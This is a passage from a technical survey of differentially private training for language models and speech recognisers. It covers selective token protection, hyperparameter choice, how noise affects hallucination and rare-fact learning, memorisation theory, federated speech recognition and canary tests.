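Tightening epsilon from 20 to 1 multiplied perplexity by 2.6 in the first study and by 1.07 in the second. Perplexity reported at a given epsilon is therefore a poor guide to the perplexity of a different model or training program. In the first study, the attack's AUC fell from 0.675 without noise to between 0.50 and 0.53 at every epsilon tested, so the stricter settings made the model much less accurate without visibly improving protection against that attack. The first study's epsilons rely on an approximation for fixed-size batches.

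### Protecting only the sensitive tokens

Most words in a private text are not secret, so adding noise to everything the model learns from the text seems wasteful. Selective methods first use software to mark the sensitive tokens. *Just Fine-tune Twice* removes these tokens and trains the model on the remaining text without noise, then trains it on the full text with noise.

Yu, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Token-Weighted Differential Privacy for LLMs*, replace the second round with a few epochs of heavy noise. In this round, marked tokens count fully towards a record's loss and most others count about a fifth as much. The program then clips the record's gradient and adds noise as usual. They compared perplexities on Wikipedia text (WikiText-2) and on a collection of task-oriented dialogues (ABCD):

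| Training | WikiText-2, GPT-2 | WikiText-2, medium | ABCD, GPT-2 | ABCD, medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.1 | 21.8 | 13.6 | 11.4 |
| Without noise | 20.5 | 15.7 | 3.4 | 3.1 |
| DP-SGD | 27.1 | 20.7 | 8.3 | 6.2 |
| Two rounds | 23.5 | 17.0 | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| Two rounds, token-weighted | 22.6 | 19.6 | 5.2 | 4.7 |
| Stated epsilon | 2.58 | 2.03 | 2.71 | 2.47 |

Both selective methods beat DP-SGD in every column. Of the two, token weighting had the lower perplexity in only one of the four columns, but it was much faster, taking 1.3 hours of GPU time for GPT-2 on WikiText-2 compared with 20.3. Yu and colleagues attribute its effect to the noise mainly damaging weights that store secrets. But their algorithm adds the same amount of noise to every weight, so this explanation needs more evidence.

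The stated epsilon covers less than it does for DP-SGD, because it applies only to the noisy round. Anything left in the text during the first round has no privacy guarantee. Even with perfect marking, an attacker may be able to tell from a record's unmarked words that it was in the data. One of the detector's settings removes the names from a question about Emma's medical procedure at St. Mary's Hospital, but leaves the words "medical procedure".

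If the software misses a card number, the first round trains on it in plain text, and noise in the second round can't restore the guarantee. Software that catches 99% of 10,000 secrets leaves 100 unprotected. When the software missed a planted six-digit number, the number's exposure after the first round was 5.6 to 8.8 bits, compared with 1.0 to 1.6 bits under DP-SGD. The token-weighted results assume that the marking is correct, which is optimistic because automatic removal missed nearly all the sensitive sentences in Downey and colleagues' test.

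Stricter marking catches more secrets but removes more of what the model should learn. The detector's broadest setting also masks pronouns, verbs, subjects and objects. After the first round with this setting, GPT-2 had a perplexity of 24.7 on WikiText-2, compared with 20.5 when trained on the full text.

### Choosing the settings

A developer can choose the four main settings in this order:

1. Set epsilon according to the data, before measuring accuracy. At an epsilon of 2, as Ertan and colleagues note, an attacker can correctly guess whether a record was in the training data at most 88% of the time. At 8, the limit is 99.97%. Epsilon is too large if the limit for the secrets that matter is close to certainty. It is too small for the available data if the finished model barely beats the pre-trained one, as happened with DP-SGD and GPT-2 medium on WikiText-2. More data or a better starting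 model may then help without weakening the guarantee.

2. Choose the batch size for the number of passes that the budget allows. The privacy accountant gives the noise multiplier for each candidate, and from that the accumulated noise. The batch is too small if doubling it still cuts this noise noticeably. It is too large if the loss is still falling steadily when the steps run out. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) used batches of 4,096 for 20 epochs, which took about 24 GPU hours per model.

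3. Lower the clipping norm until it shortens nearly every gradient. The developer should check this on similar public text, because gradient lengths reveal something about private data. The norm is too large if many gradients are shorter than it, since they gain nothing from the extra noise. If the average loss falls but unusual records stay badly predicted, clipping may be holding back the gradients that the model needs, and a higher norm is worth testing.

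4. Tune the learning rate last, again on public text if possible, because the best value depends on the other three. Short runs with large batches need a high rate. Stock and colleagues trained for 186,000 steps and needed a low one, 0.0001, to keep training from diverging. The 2026 study with batches of 4,096 also used 0.0001, but raised LoRA's scaling setting from 32 to 512, which has much the same effect as a higher rate. The rate is too high if the loss jumps around or starts to rise, and too low if the model has hardly changed by the end. If two rates give similar accuracy, the lower one is safer, because higher rates increased memorisation in Hu and colleagues' experiments.

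## Rare facts and false statements in models trained with noise

Noise makes both private details and rare useful facts harder to learn. When a language model has not learned a fact, it usually writes something plausible but false, which researchers call a hallucination. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, published in September 2026, Krithika Ramesh and colleagues measured how much the added noise worsens this problem.

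### Writing about new topics

They fine-tuned GPT-J on 20,355 Wikipedia articles. Of these, 231 articles on science and 124 on AI dated from after the cutoff for GPT-J's pre-training data. The other 20,000 were random articles that GPT-J had probably already trained on. The researchers then gave each model the title of an article and had it write the text, about four times per topic. A second language model split the text into single claims and checked each one against the real article. The score is the percentage of claims that the real article supports:

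| Model | AI topics | Science topics | Older articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9 | 52.1 | 29.7 |
| Fine-tuned without noise | 37.7 | 56.1 | 30.4 |
| Fine-tuned at ε = 16 | 33.8 | 53.6 | 29.5 |
| Fine-tuned at ε = 8 | 31.6 | 53.5 | 30.6 |
| Fine-tuned without noise, new articles left out | 30.3 | 52.6 | – |

The 250 older articles come from GPT-J's pre-training data and were not in the fine-tuning data. Noise made no significant difference on them, so it does not seem to damage what a model has already learned.

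On the new topics, all four differences between the noisy models and the model fine-tuned without noise are significant if the test counts every generated text separately. This overstates the evidence because texts on the same topic are not independent. In a stricter test that compared only the worst text on each topic, three differences remained significant, but the one for AI topics at an epsilon of 16 did not (p = 0.079).

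The choice of checker also affects the scores. With a DeepSeek model as the checker, the models trained with noise scored slightly lower on science topics at a low sampling temperature, but the gap nearly disappeared at temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0.

The lower scores mostly reflect missing knowledge. On AI topics, the average text contained 11.1 claims without noise and 10.2 at an epsilon of 8. Multiplying by the scores gives a rough count:

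| AI topics | Correct claims per text | Unsupported claims per text |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 4.2 | 6.9 |
| ε = 16 | 3.6 | 7.0 |
| ε = 8 | 3.2 | 7.0 |

The number of unsupported claims hardly changed, while the number of correct ones fell by almost a quarter. In the last row of the first table, a model that learned to write Wikipedia articles but never trained on the new ones scored lower than both noisy models. The noisy models had therefore learned some of the new material, though much less than the model trained without noise.

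Ramesh and colleagues also looked for claims that a model repeated across several texts on one topic. In texts about AlphaEvolve, an AI system from Google DeepMind, both models trained with noise repeatedly described a video game. The model trained without noise called it a tool for generating molecular structures, which is also wrong. On AI topics, the ratio of correct to incorrect repeated claims fell from 0.49 without noise to 0.34 at an epsilon of 8. The ratio was 0.35 for the model that had never trained on the new articles, so a failure to learn explains the result about as well as the paper's conclusion that noise systematically shifts a model towards false content.

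The training runs differed in batch size and number of epochs as well as in noise. The noisy models trained for 20 epochs with batches of 4,096, and the model without noise trained for 15 epochs with batches of 8, so it made 384 times as many updates. A model trained without noise on the large batches would show how much of the gap comes from the noise. The privacy unit is also unclear, because the paper describes it as a 512-token sequence in some places and a whole document in another.

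### What human readers found

Five computer science graduate students checked claims from the AI articles. The researchers chose 15 topics where the automatic score was at least 50% for both models, and 15 where it was below 50% for both. The students judged whether each claim was true and whether the source article supported it:

| Automatic score | Model | True | Supported by the source |
|---|---|---|---|
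| At least 50% | No noise | 51% | 54% |
| | ε = 16 | 43% | 32% |
| Below 50% | No noise | 18% | 19% |
| | ε = 16 | 17% | 9% |

The automatic checker scored both models in the same band on these topics, but the students found much less support for the noisy model's claims, so the checker may underestimate the harm from noise. Its judgements also matched the students' less often on the noisy model's text. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, agreement about support was 0.23 to 0.34 for the noisy model and 0.48 to 0.49 for the other. But the sample is small, and the difference in truth among the weaker texts is negligible.

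### Why perplexity misses false statements

On science topics, the model with an epsilon of 16 often had a lower perplexity than the one trained without noise, even though a smaller share of the claims in its texts were correct. Ramesh and colleagues appear to have measured perplexity on the generated texts, where a low value means that the wording is predictable. A false claim can be worded as predictably as a true one, since "It was founded in 2015" is as predictable as "It was founded in 2021" regardless of which date is correct.

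Perplexity on real text has a similar weakness, because few tokens carry facts. Take a passage of 100 tokens in which one token is a year. Suppose noise lowers the probability of the correct year from 50% to 5%, but the noisy model predicts each of the other 99 tokens slightly better, by 0.03 nats:

Extra loss on the year = ln(0.50 / 0.05) = 2.30

Loss saved on the other tokens = 99 × 0.03 = 2.97

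Change in average loss = (2.30 − 2.97) / 100 = −0.007

Perplexity improves by 0.7%, although the model now usually gets the year wrong. A developer who cares about facts has to test them separately.

In *Differentially-private text generation degrades output language quality* (2025), Çano and Habernal examined other aspects of quality, including grammar and variety of vocabulary. Their models wrote shorter texts when trained with DP. The noisy models in the Wikipedia experiment also wrote shorter texts, but only by about 5% to 11%, so they did not avoid errors by writing much less.

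### Facts in a privately pre-trained model

Ramesh and colleagues gave the same titles to VaultGemma and several models pre-trained without noise:

| Model | AI topics | Science topics | Older articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B (ε = 2) | 43.2 | 39.5 | 22.0 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 51.9 | 50.4 | 26.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 49.4 | 50.3 | 28.7 |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | 27.7 | 39.1 | 17.6 |

VaultGemma scored significantly lower than both Gemma 3 1B and Gemma 2 2B. As on the standard tests, different training data may explain part of the gap to Gemma 3 1B. Gemma 2 2B trained on the same data mixture as VaultGemma but has about twice as many weights, so that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of noise either.

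The science result is the most worrying. GPT-2's average was not significantly different from VaultGemma's, and GPT-2 was slightly ahead in a comparison of only the worst text on each topic, even though its training data excluded Wikipedia and ended before these articles existed. However, the older web pages in that data may have covered many of the same scientific ideas. On AI topics, most of which were new since 2019, VaultGemma was more than 15 points ahead. Private pre-training can therefore teach a model recent facts, at least those that many documents mention.

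### How often a fact has to occur

To control frequency exactly, the researchers invented 30 facts such as "the capital of zephyria is mordath". They divided them into six groups of five and showed each fact 1, 3, 7, 15, 30 or 60 times per epoch, for 15 epochs. They trained GPT-2 on these facts with a clipping norm of 1 and batches of 64. They counted a group as learned if the model gave the correct answers an average probability of at least 50%. These are the results for a pre-trained GPT-2:

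| Noise multiplier | Epsilon | Copies per epoch needed | Copies over the whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No DP | 1 | 15 |
| 0.1 | 1,311 | 7 or 30 (the paper gives both) | 105 or 450 |
| 0.3 | 108 | Not stated | – |
| 0.5 | 30 | 60 | 900 |
| 0.7 | 13 | More than 60 | More than 900 |
| 1.0 | 6 | More than 60 | More than 900 |

At an epsilon of 13 or below, the model learned none of the facts. A GPT-2 trained from random weights needed 30 copies of a fact per epoch to learn it at an epsilon of 1,311, and learned none at any smaller epsilon. Ramesh and colleagues conclude that models fine-tuned with meaningful privacy guarantees will probably not learn most facts, because few facts appear that often in real data.

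The experiment is too small to support that conclusion. If a model learns none of five facts, the true share it would learn could still be as high as 45%, with 95% confidence. The training setup also made the noise unusually harmful. The six groups total only 580 records per epoch, which roughly fits the reported epsilons if the training data contained nothing else. With batches of 64 and a noise multiplier of 0.7, the noise-batch ratio was about 0.011, roughly 9,000 times VaultGemma's. VaultGemma has a much stronger privacy guarantee but can still answer questions about widely repeated facts.

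The privacy guarantee did not prevent learning here. The limit on guessing a secret, e^ε · p + δ, applies equally to a useful fact. With 30 invented answers, p is about 1/30, and at an epsilon of 6.4, e^ε is about 600. The bound therefore allows the model to answer correctly every time, even if the fact appears only once in the training data. The model failed because of how the noise affected this training run. Larger batches and more data might have given a different result at the same epsilon.

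For real facts, the guarantee can be the obstacle, but only when very few records contain them. Suppose a question has 10,000 equally likely answers, epsilon is 2 per sequence, and delta is negligible:

| Sequences containing the fact | Highest possible chance of a correct answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07% |
| 2 | 0.5% |
| 4 | 30% |
| 5 or more | No limit |

The privacy guarantee stops mattering at about five sequences, while the experiment used hundreds of copies. Between these numbers, the outcome depends on batch size, the amount of data and the learning rate. Nobody seems to have measured the outcome across this range for a large model.

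### Flatter predictions

Ramesh and colleagues suggest that noise causes false statements by flattening the model's predictions, which spreads probability over more tokens. They start from a theorem that Kalai and Vempala proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). A model is calibrated if, among the statements to which it gives a certain probability, that share turns out to be true. Leaving out small terms, the theorem says:

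Hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen exactly once − miscalibration

Suppose a collection contains 1,000 statements about people's birthplaces, 200 of which occur only once. By a standard statistical estimate, about 20% of further statements from the same source would be new. A calibrated model therefore assigns about 20% of its probability to statements that were not in the collection. Most plausible unseen statements are false, so about 20% of the statements it generates will be false.

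The theorem covers facts that no pattern in the data could reveal. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) adds that such errors are inevitable only for base models, which have had no training after pre-training. Further training can make a model less calibrated and less often wrong. Ramesh and colleagues did not test whether a model trained with noise could learn to express uncertainty or decline to answer.

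Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theorem on bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it. When these models were trained on facts about films, the hallucination rate rose from about 0 to 50% as the share of facts appearing once in the training data rose from 0 to 100%. In larger language models they trained, repeating as little as 5% of the training examples cut hallucination by up to 40%, but made the models overconfident about facts in the training data. Repetition also weakens the privacy guarantee with every copy of a record.

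Ramesh and colleagues built a similar bigram model from invented facts about 40 people, 25 foods and 25 places. When they added Laplace noise to its counts and set negative results to zero, the hallucination rate rose with the noise. Here is how that happens at an epsilon of 1, where the noise has a scale of 3. The training data has about five records per person. Suppose all five for one person name the same food:

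Average noisy count for the correct food ≈ 5.3

Average noisy count for each of the other 24 foods = 1.5

Share of the total for the correct food ≈ 5.3 / (5.3 + 24 × 1.5) ≈ 13%

Without noise, the correct food would have had 100%. Each wrong food gains only a little, but there are many of them. This shows how adding noise to counts creates false statements. DP-SGD adds noise to gradients instead, so it may not have the same effect.

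GPT-J's effective vocabulary, which is the exponential of the entropy of its next-token distribution, grew as epsilon shrank. This measure equals 4 when the model gives four tokens a probability of 25% each. The number of tokens needed to cover 90% of the probability also grew.

Flatness alone can't explain the false statements, because the predictions also became flatter on the older articles, where the scores barely changed. Ramesh and colleagues point out that the noisy and non-private models agreed more about the likely tokens on those articles, with an overlap of 0.71 at an epsilon of 16, compared with 0.62 on new ones. A model can be less certain and still rank the correct word first. On new topics, the noisy model often ranked the wrong words near the top, as we would expect if it had not learned the facts. Part of the difference in flatness may also arise because the model trained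 without noise had made many passes over the articles used in the test and would predict them confidently.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) found that DP training can have the opposite effect on confidence. In *A Closer Look at the Calibration of Differentially Private Learners*, text and image classifiers fine-tuned at an epsilon of 8 became overconfident. On a task that matches questions with sentences containing the answer, accuracy fell from 91% to 85%, while the average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 3 to 15 percentage points. They identified clipping as a major cause. Rescaling the model's outputs on held-out data, also with DP, reduced the gap about threefold on average across seven tasks and hardly affected accuracy.

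The two findings don't contradict each other, because a classifier with two or three labels differs greatly from a model choosing among tens of thousands of tokens. But a developer can't assume that DP always flattens predictions, and rescaling confidence would not supply a missing fact. *PEARL*, by Joo, Koh and Jung (2026), reports flatter predictions and more hallucination when noise is added to a model's outputs as it answers from retrieved documents.

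### Can frequency separate public facts from private ones?

A medical archive might contain a report of a rare drug reaction and a patient's home address. A developer would want the model to learn the reaction and not the address, but each appears in only one record. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) develops a theory of why accurate models have to memorise such rare cases.

Feldman describes data as a mixture of a few common types and many rare ones, such as bird species photographed from different angles. Suppose a dataset of n examples contains one example of some type. Memorising its label helps if the type makes up about 1/n of all cases, because the type will probably come up again, but is almost useless if the type is far rarer. It's impossible to tell from one example how rare its type is, so the most accurate strategy is to memorise the label in either case.

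To put a number on this, Feldman considers 50,000 types whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, under which the tenth most common type is a tenth as common as the first. In a sample of 50,000 examples, about 17% are the only one of their type. With ten equally likely labels, a model that memorises none of these examples guesses wrong on 90% of them, and each mistake costs about 0.47/n in accuracy on new data:

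Extra error ≈ 0.17 × 0.47 × 0.9 ≈ 7 percentage points

The best possible method has an error of about 15%, so not memorising raises the error by almost half. The increase is larger for small groups. In another of Feldman's examples, two groups each contain 5,000 types, but one has 50,000 training examples and the other has 10,000. An epsilon of about 1.8 adds at least 1.5 percentage points of error in the larger group and 3.5 in the smaller one.

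This theory concerns labels, while a language model may memorise whole passages. Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020), in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, extended it to a simplified version of next-word prediction. They proved that any sufficiently accurate method must store nearly everything about many of the examples that are alone in their group, including details irrelevant to the task, which are often the most sensitive part of the data. This is because the relevant details can't be identified without more examples of the same kind.

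The proofs rely on assumptions that real text does not meet. Brown, Bun and colleagues assume that the groups are independent, but knowledge of one drug often helps to predict another. They expect a weaker version of the result to hold without that assumption. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) describes it as unclear how far such results apply to typical datasets. More data also reduces the need to memorise. In *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025) proved for several simple classification problems that a model needs to store less information about its training examples as their number grows.

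Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data*, analysed a two-layer network trained with DP-SGD and found that clipping and noise both weaken its memory of rare patterns. Clipping shrinks each update that would store such a pattern, and noise disturbs what the network has already stored. The error on rare cases was significantly larger than the overall error. They confirmed this in experiments, but only with small image networks.

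How often a fact appears in the training data can't separate useful rare facts from private ones. *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorisation research, notes that even useful and mislabelled rare examples can't be told apart during training. Private facts can also appear often, since fifty emails may discuss one employee's illness. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (Brown, Lee and colleagues, 2022) points out that language models can't judge the context and sensitivity of a text.

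The developer has to make that distinction before training. Public reference works can go into pre-training without noise, and the results on older articles suggest that private fine-tuning will leave that knowledge largely intact. If a useful fact occurs only in the private data, someone can check whether it is safe to publish and, if so, add it to the public data. Otherwise the developer has to collect more records that contain it, or accept that the model will probably get it wrong.

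## Speech recognition: noise level and word error rate

Recordings carry a speaker's voice and accent as well as the words, so a speech recogniser can leak more about a person than a text model can. Developers usually train speech recognisers in two stages. They first pre-train an encoder, which converts audio into numbers, on recordings without transcripts. They then attach a decoder, which converts those numbers into text, and fine-tune the model on transcribed speech. Adding noise during one stage protects only the recordings used in that stage.

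### How much noise an encoder tolerates

*Training Large ASR Encoders with Differential Privacy* (ASR stands for automatic speech recognition) reports what noise does in the first stage. The researchers pre-trained an encoder with 300 million weights for a million steps on LibriLight, a large collection of audiobook recordings, in batches of 512. They then fine-tuned it without noise on LibriSpeech, a transcribed collection that they treated as public. LibriSpeech has two test sets, "clean" and the harder "other". The last column gives the factor by which the data and the batches would have to grow for an epsilon of 10:

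| Noise multiplier | WER, clean (%) | WER, other (%) | Growth needed for ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clipping only) | 2.21 | 4.29 | – |
| 0.0001 | 2.24 | 4.51 | 5,450 |
| 0.0005 | 2.57 | 5.98 | 1,070 |
| 0.001 | 3.54 | 8.31 | 530 |
| 0.005 | 10.98 | 22.62 | 105 |
| 0.01 | 15.38 | 29.62 | 52 |
| No pre-training | 4.43 | 11.23 | – |

A noisy encoder is useful only if it gives a lower word error rate (WER) than the model in the last row, which was fine-tuned from random weights. The encoder with a noise multiplier of 0.001 meets this condition. At 0.005, the WER is about twice that of the model without pre-training, and above 0.01 it is 100%.

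Training noise increased errors more on the harder recordings. At a noise multiplier of 0.0005, errors rose by 16% on the clean set and by 39% on the harder set. The increase at 0.0001 may be due to chance. When the researchers varied the clipping norm between 0.5 and 10 without adding noise, the word error rate on the harder set ranged from 4.29% to 4.88% with no clear pattern.

Both these multipliers and the batch sizes were much smaller than VaultGemma's, whose multiplier was 0.614. The ratio of multiplier to batch size (σ/B) is about 1 millionth at a multiplier of 0.0005 and 2 millionths at 0.001, compared with 1.2 millionths for VaultGemma. The speech encoder therefore had trouble at roughly the amount of noise per averaged gradient that VaultGemma trained with.

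### An epsilon of 10 by extrapolation

None of these runs has a meaningful guarantee. A noise multiplier of 0.01 over a million steps gives an epsilon in the billions. The researchers instead calculated what epsilon would be if the dataset, the batch size and the noise multiplier were all larger by the same factor. The averaged gradient would then contain as much noise as before, and each record would take part equally often, so they assumed that WER would stay the same. For an epsilon of 10, the multiplier has to reach a little over 0.5:

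0.0001 × 5,450 = 0.545

0.001 × 530 = 0.53

0.01 × 52 = 0.52

With a factor of 52, each batch would hold about 27,000 recordings. With a factor of 5,450, it would hold 2.8 million, which is nearly the size of the original dataset as inferred from the stated values of delta. The noise levels that keep the encoder accurate therefore require an unrealistic amount of audio, and the encoder is unusable at the noise level that requires the least.

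As with text, larger batches alone would not be enough. With the original dataset, epsilon fell below 10 only with a noise multiplier of 0.1, and training diverged at that noise level.

Nobody has tested the assumption about WER at factors close to these. The keyboard experiments by Xu and colleagues support it for a 13-fold increase, but McKenna and colleagues' smallest text model did worse with larger batches at the same noise-batch ratio. An extrapolated epsilon is best read as a plan for a training run, because it gives no protection to people whose voices were used in the actual run.

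### What three remedies recovered

*Training Large ASR Encoders with Differential Privacy* describes three ways to make the encoder tolerate more noise, including a warm start and per-layer clipping. For the warm start, the researchers treated a random 1% of LibriLight as public and pre-trained on it without noise before starting the noisy training. Per-layer clipping sets larger bounds for larger layers.

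The third is to freeze some layers. During the warm start, the program calculates the average squared gradient per weight in each layer. It then freezes the layers with the highest averages, up to 1% of all weights, for the noisy stage. These were small sets of weights that shift or rescale a layer's values. In a shorter test at a multiplier of 0.001, freezing them lowered WER on the harder set from 9.25% to 6.52%. Freezing the other 99% instead lowered it only to 8.66%.

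Each column adds one remedy to those on its left. The entries are WER on the clean and the harder set:

| Noise multiplier | None | Warm start | Per-layer clipping | Frozen layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 2.57 / 5.98 | 3.82 / 7.65 | 2.78 / 5.90 | 2.67 / 5.74 |
| 0.001 | 3.54 / 8.31 | 4.03 / 8.62 | 2.85 / 6.02 | 2.81 / 5.89 |
| 0.005 | 10.98 / 22.62 | 6.34 / 13.88 | 3.78 / 8.09 | 3.19 / 7.17 |
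| 0.01 | 15.38 / 29.62 | 8.16 / 17.42 | 100 / 100 | 3.78 / 8.41 |

The warm start made results worse at the two lower noise levels and much better at the two higher ones. Per-layer clipping helped at every noise level except 0.01, where training diverged until the researchers also froze layers. At 0.0005, using all three methods together gave results only slightly better than using none.

The private data contributed little to the result in the bottom right entry. An encoder pre-trained on only the public 1% reached a WER of 3.88 on the clean set and 8.94 on the harder one. Adding the entire private collection at a multiplier of 0.01 improved these figures by just 0.1 and 0.5 points. At 0.001, the improvement on the harder set was 3 points, about two thirds of what the full collection brings without noise, but reaching an epsilon of 10 would then require 530 times as much data. Where training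 diverged, mainly at high noise, the researchers also reported results from a checkpoint a fifth of the way through.

### Fine-tuning with the full amount of noise

Fine-tuning takes fewer steps, so a developer can add enough noise for a real guarantee. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Differentially Private Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning for Large ASR Models*, started from an encoder with 600 million weights and fine-tuned it on LibriSpeech at an epsilon of 10, without extrapolation. They gave every noisy method about the same computing time and chose the best batch size for each:

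| Weights trained | Batch size | WER, clean (%) | WER, other (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 512 | 9.2 | 12.4 |
| LoRA | 6,144 | 7.0 | 9.9 |
| Small added layers (adapters) | 4,096 | 6.0 | 9.2 |
| Bias terms | 2,048 | 6.1 | 9.1 |
| Bias terms, after synthetic speech | 2,048 | 4.6 | 8.1 |
| All, without noise | – | 1.9 | 3.4 |

Bias terms are constants that a layer adds to its output whatever the input. They made up 0.4% of the weights trained in full fine-tuning, so training only the bias terms makes the noise vector about 16 times shorter. This gave the worst results of all the methods without noise, but the best with noise and batches of 512, with word error rates of 7.8 / 10.9.

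Liu and colleagues suggest that speech models can adapt within a small set of directions, and that noise does more damage outside it because the loss curves sharply there, but they did not measure the curvature. The advantage of training bias terms was also small. LoRA reached a word error rate of 11.0% on the harder set once they had tuned its starting values, and adapters matched bias-term training when batches were larger. The results are much stronger evidence for training few weights than for training bias terms in particular.

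Parameters in layer normalisation, the steps that rescale values inside the network, may be unusually sensitive to noise. This could explain why these results seem to contradict the encoder experiments, where freezing bias terms helped. Training all the bias terms made fine-tuning diverge too, until the researchers froze those in layer normalisation, and the weights frozen in the encoder also included normalisation weights. However, neither experiment isolated the normalisation parameters.

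The synthetic speech consisted of 20,000 utterances of seven random words each, in four voices. Training on it first gave the bias terms and the new decoder better starting values without using anybody's recordings. However, the words came from the 10,000 most frequent in the harder test set, which may have made the result look slightly better than it should.

Even the best noisy model made about 2.4 times as many errors as the model without noise. The delta in its privacy guarantee was also too large. At 3.52 × 10⁻⁶, it was only just below 1/N for LibriSpeech's roughly 281,000 training utterances, but it should be far smaller than 1/N.

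A more recent experiment also added all of its noise. Lin (2026), in *Privacy-Enhancing Federated Child Speech Recognition Using Machine Learning*, fine-tuned Whisper-small, an OpenAI recogniser with 244 million weights, on stories told by 377 children, some of them with a language disorder. Two simulated clinics each trained on their own recordings, and a server averaged their models after every round. Before fine-tuning, the recogniser had a WER of 45.4%:

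| Steps per clinic | No noise | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 9.2 | 23.1 | – |
| 16,000 | 9.1 | 18.7 | 24.0 |
| 24,000 | – | 16.8 | 21.3 |

Noisy training kept improving long after training without noise had levelled off. But Lin states epsilons of 35 and 4.9 for four rounds, and these values match 8,000 steps. The best WERs took 24,000 steps, for which the approximate formula gives epsilons of about 86 and 8. The guarantee for each child is far weaker still, because it covers a single recording and each child contributed ten or more. The noise probably reduced accuracy more than necessary because the batch size was only 16.

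Lin recovered much of the accuracy lost to noise by letting each clinic keep a store of its own recordings and transcripts, which the recogniser searches as it transcribes. At σ = 1, this lowered the word error rate from 21.3% to 11.9%. The store has no added noise, so the model's privacy guarantee would not cover sharing it.

An average error rate can also hide a complete failure on some speakers. Wen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Private Speech Classification without Collapse*, trained a classifier on 20,000 recordings to predict which of three gender labels a speaker had given. At an epsilon of 0.12, it gave every recording the same label. Judging by its scores, that label was correct about 74% of the time, so accuracy alone would have hidden the failure. At an epsilon of 0.50, it still gave one label to 93% of recordings. The experiment tested classification, with batches of only 32,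 but developers of speech recognisers should also report WER separately for accents, age groups and languages.

### Federated training on phones

Voice assistants have millions of users, which makes the data requirements easier to meet. Pelikan, Azam and colleagues at Apple tested this approach in *Enabling Differentially Private Federated Learning for Speech Recognition* (2023) and published their final results in 2025. They first trained a model with about 250 million weights, without noise, on 100 hours of LibriSpeech. They then fine-tuned it on Common Voice, a collection of volunteers' recordings, treating each of 34,753 English speakers as a user with a phone. The privacy unit was all of one speaker's recordings.

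The starting model had a WER of 61.2% on Common Voice. Federated fine-tuning without noise lowered it to 19.1%, and ordinary central training reached 17.8%. With noise, the researchers sampled 1,024 speakers per round for about 2,000 rounds, then extrapolated to larger populations:

| Users | Phones per round | Noise multiplier | Epsilon | WER (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34,753 | 1,024 | 0.003 | 120 million | 20.4 |
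| 7 million | 204,800 | 0.61 | 42 | 20.4 (assumed) |
| 70 million | 204,800 | 0.61 | 7.2 | 20.4 (assumed) |
| 34,753 | 1,024 | 0.010 | 11 million | 23.7 |
| 7 million | 204,800 | 2.05 | 4.5 | 23.7 (assumed) |

An epsilon of 7.2 would raise WER by 1.3 points compared with federated training without noise, or by 2.6 points compared with central training. The method depends heavily on population size. A company with 7 million users would have to accept either an epsilon of 42 or a WER of 23.7%. The extrapolation multiplies the number of phones by 200. This assumption is plausible because more phones per round consistently improved accuracy in the experiments without noise, but the researchers lacked the resources to test it.

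Per-layer clipping made the difference. With one clipping norm for the whole model, the same noise gave a WER of 31.1%. Updates to the attention layers were about a tenth as long as those to the normalisation layers. Take two layers with updates of length 0.6 and 0.06, and a clipping norm of 0.01:

Clipped together: 0.00995 and 0.000995

Clipped separately, each to 0.01/√2: 0.00707 and 0.00707

The total length is at most 0.01 in both cases, so the noise is the same, but the second layer's signal is seven times stronger. The server also used LAMB, an optimiser that scales each layer's step to the size of its weights. In training without noise, LAMB let the researchers clip updates from an average length of 0.7 to 10⁻⁸ without harming the model.

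Per-layer clipping can fail in newer speech recognisers that combine a speech encoder with a large language model. Luque, López and Sant (2026), in *Component-Aware Differential Privacy for Federated Multilingual Speech-LLMs*, trained LoRA adapters for such models on audiobooks in eight languages from 316 speakers. In one model, the encoder held 73% of the trainable weights, but the norm of its updates was about a tenth of that of the language model's updates. Clipping bounds based on layer size therefore gave the encoder 73% of the squared clipping norm, far more than it needed, and the language model's updates were heavily clipped. WER was far higher than with ordinary clipping, or training collapsed.

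Their remedy is to divide the squared clipping norm between the two parts first, with 5% for the encoder and 95% for the language model, and then among the layers within each part. This leaves the overall bound, epsilon and delta unchanged. Luque and colleagues report that it restores WER to about the level of ordinary clipping. In another model, where the update lengths differed only 1.7-fold, bounds that adapt to the observed lengths were enough. A developer can measure these lengths on public speech before choosing a method.

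They also describe the split as giving the encoder 4.47 times stronger noise relative to its own bound, which should help to protect voices. But the noise multiplier for the whole model was only 0.1. With 30% of the speakers in each of 40 rounds, that corresponds to an epsilon on the order of 1,000. These runs therefore show how clipping behaves, but not how much a useful level of privacy would raise the word error rate.

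### Testing recognisers with fast speech

The usual canary test works badly on a speech recogniser, because a good one can transcribe a random sentence from the audio even if it has never heard that sentence. Wang, Thakkar and Mathews (2023), in *Unintended Memorization in Large ASR Models, and How to Mitigate It*, planted sentences of seven random words at normal speed and measured low exposure, even for repeated canaries.

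They then generated the same kind of canary at four times normal speed. A recogniser that had not trained on these canaries got nearly every character wrong, so a correct transcript was clear evidence of memorisation. They ranked each canary's character error rate, which counts wrong letters instead of wrong words, against the rates for 20,000 fast sentences held out of training. This allows a maximum exposure of about 14.3 bits. In a model with 600 million weights, canaries that appeared 16 times in the training data almost always reached the maximum.

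### Clipping without noise

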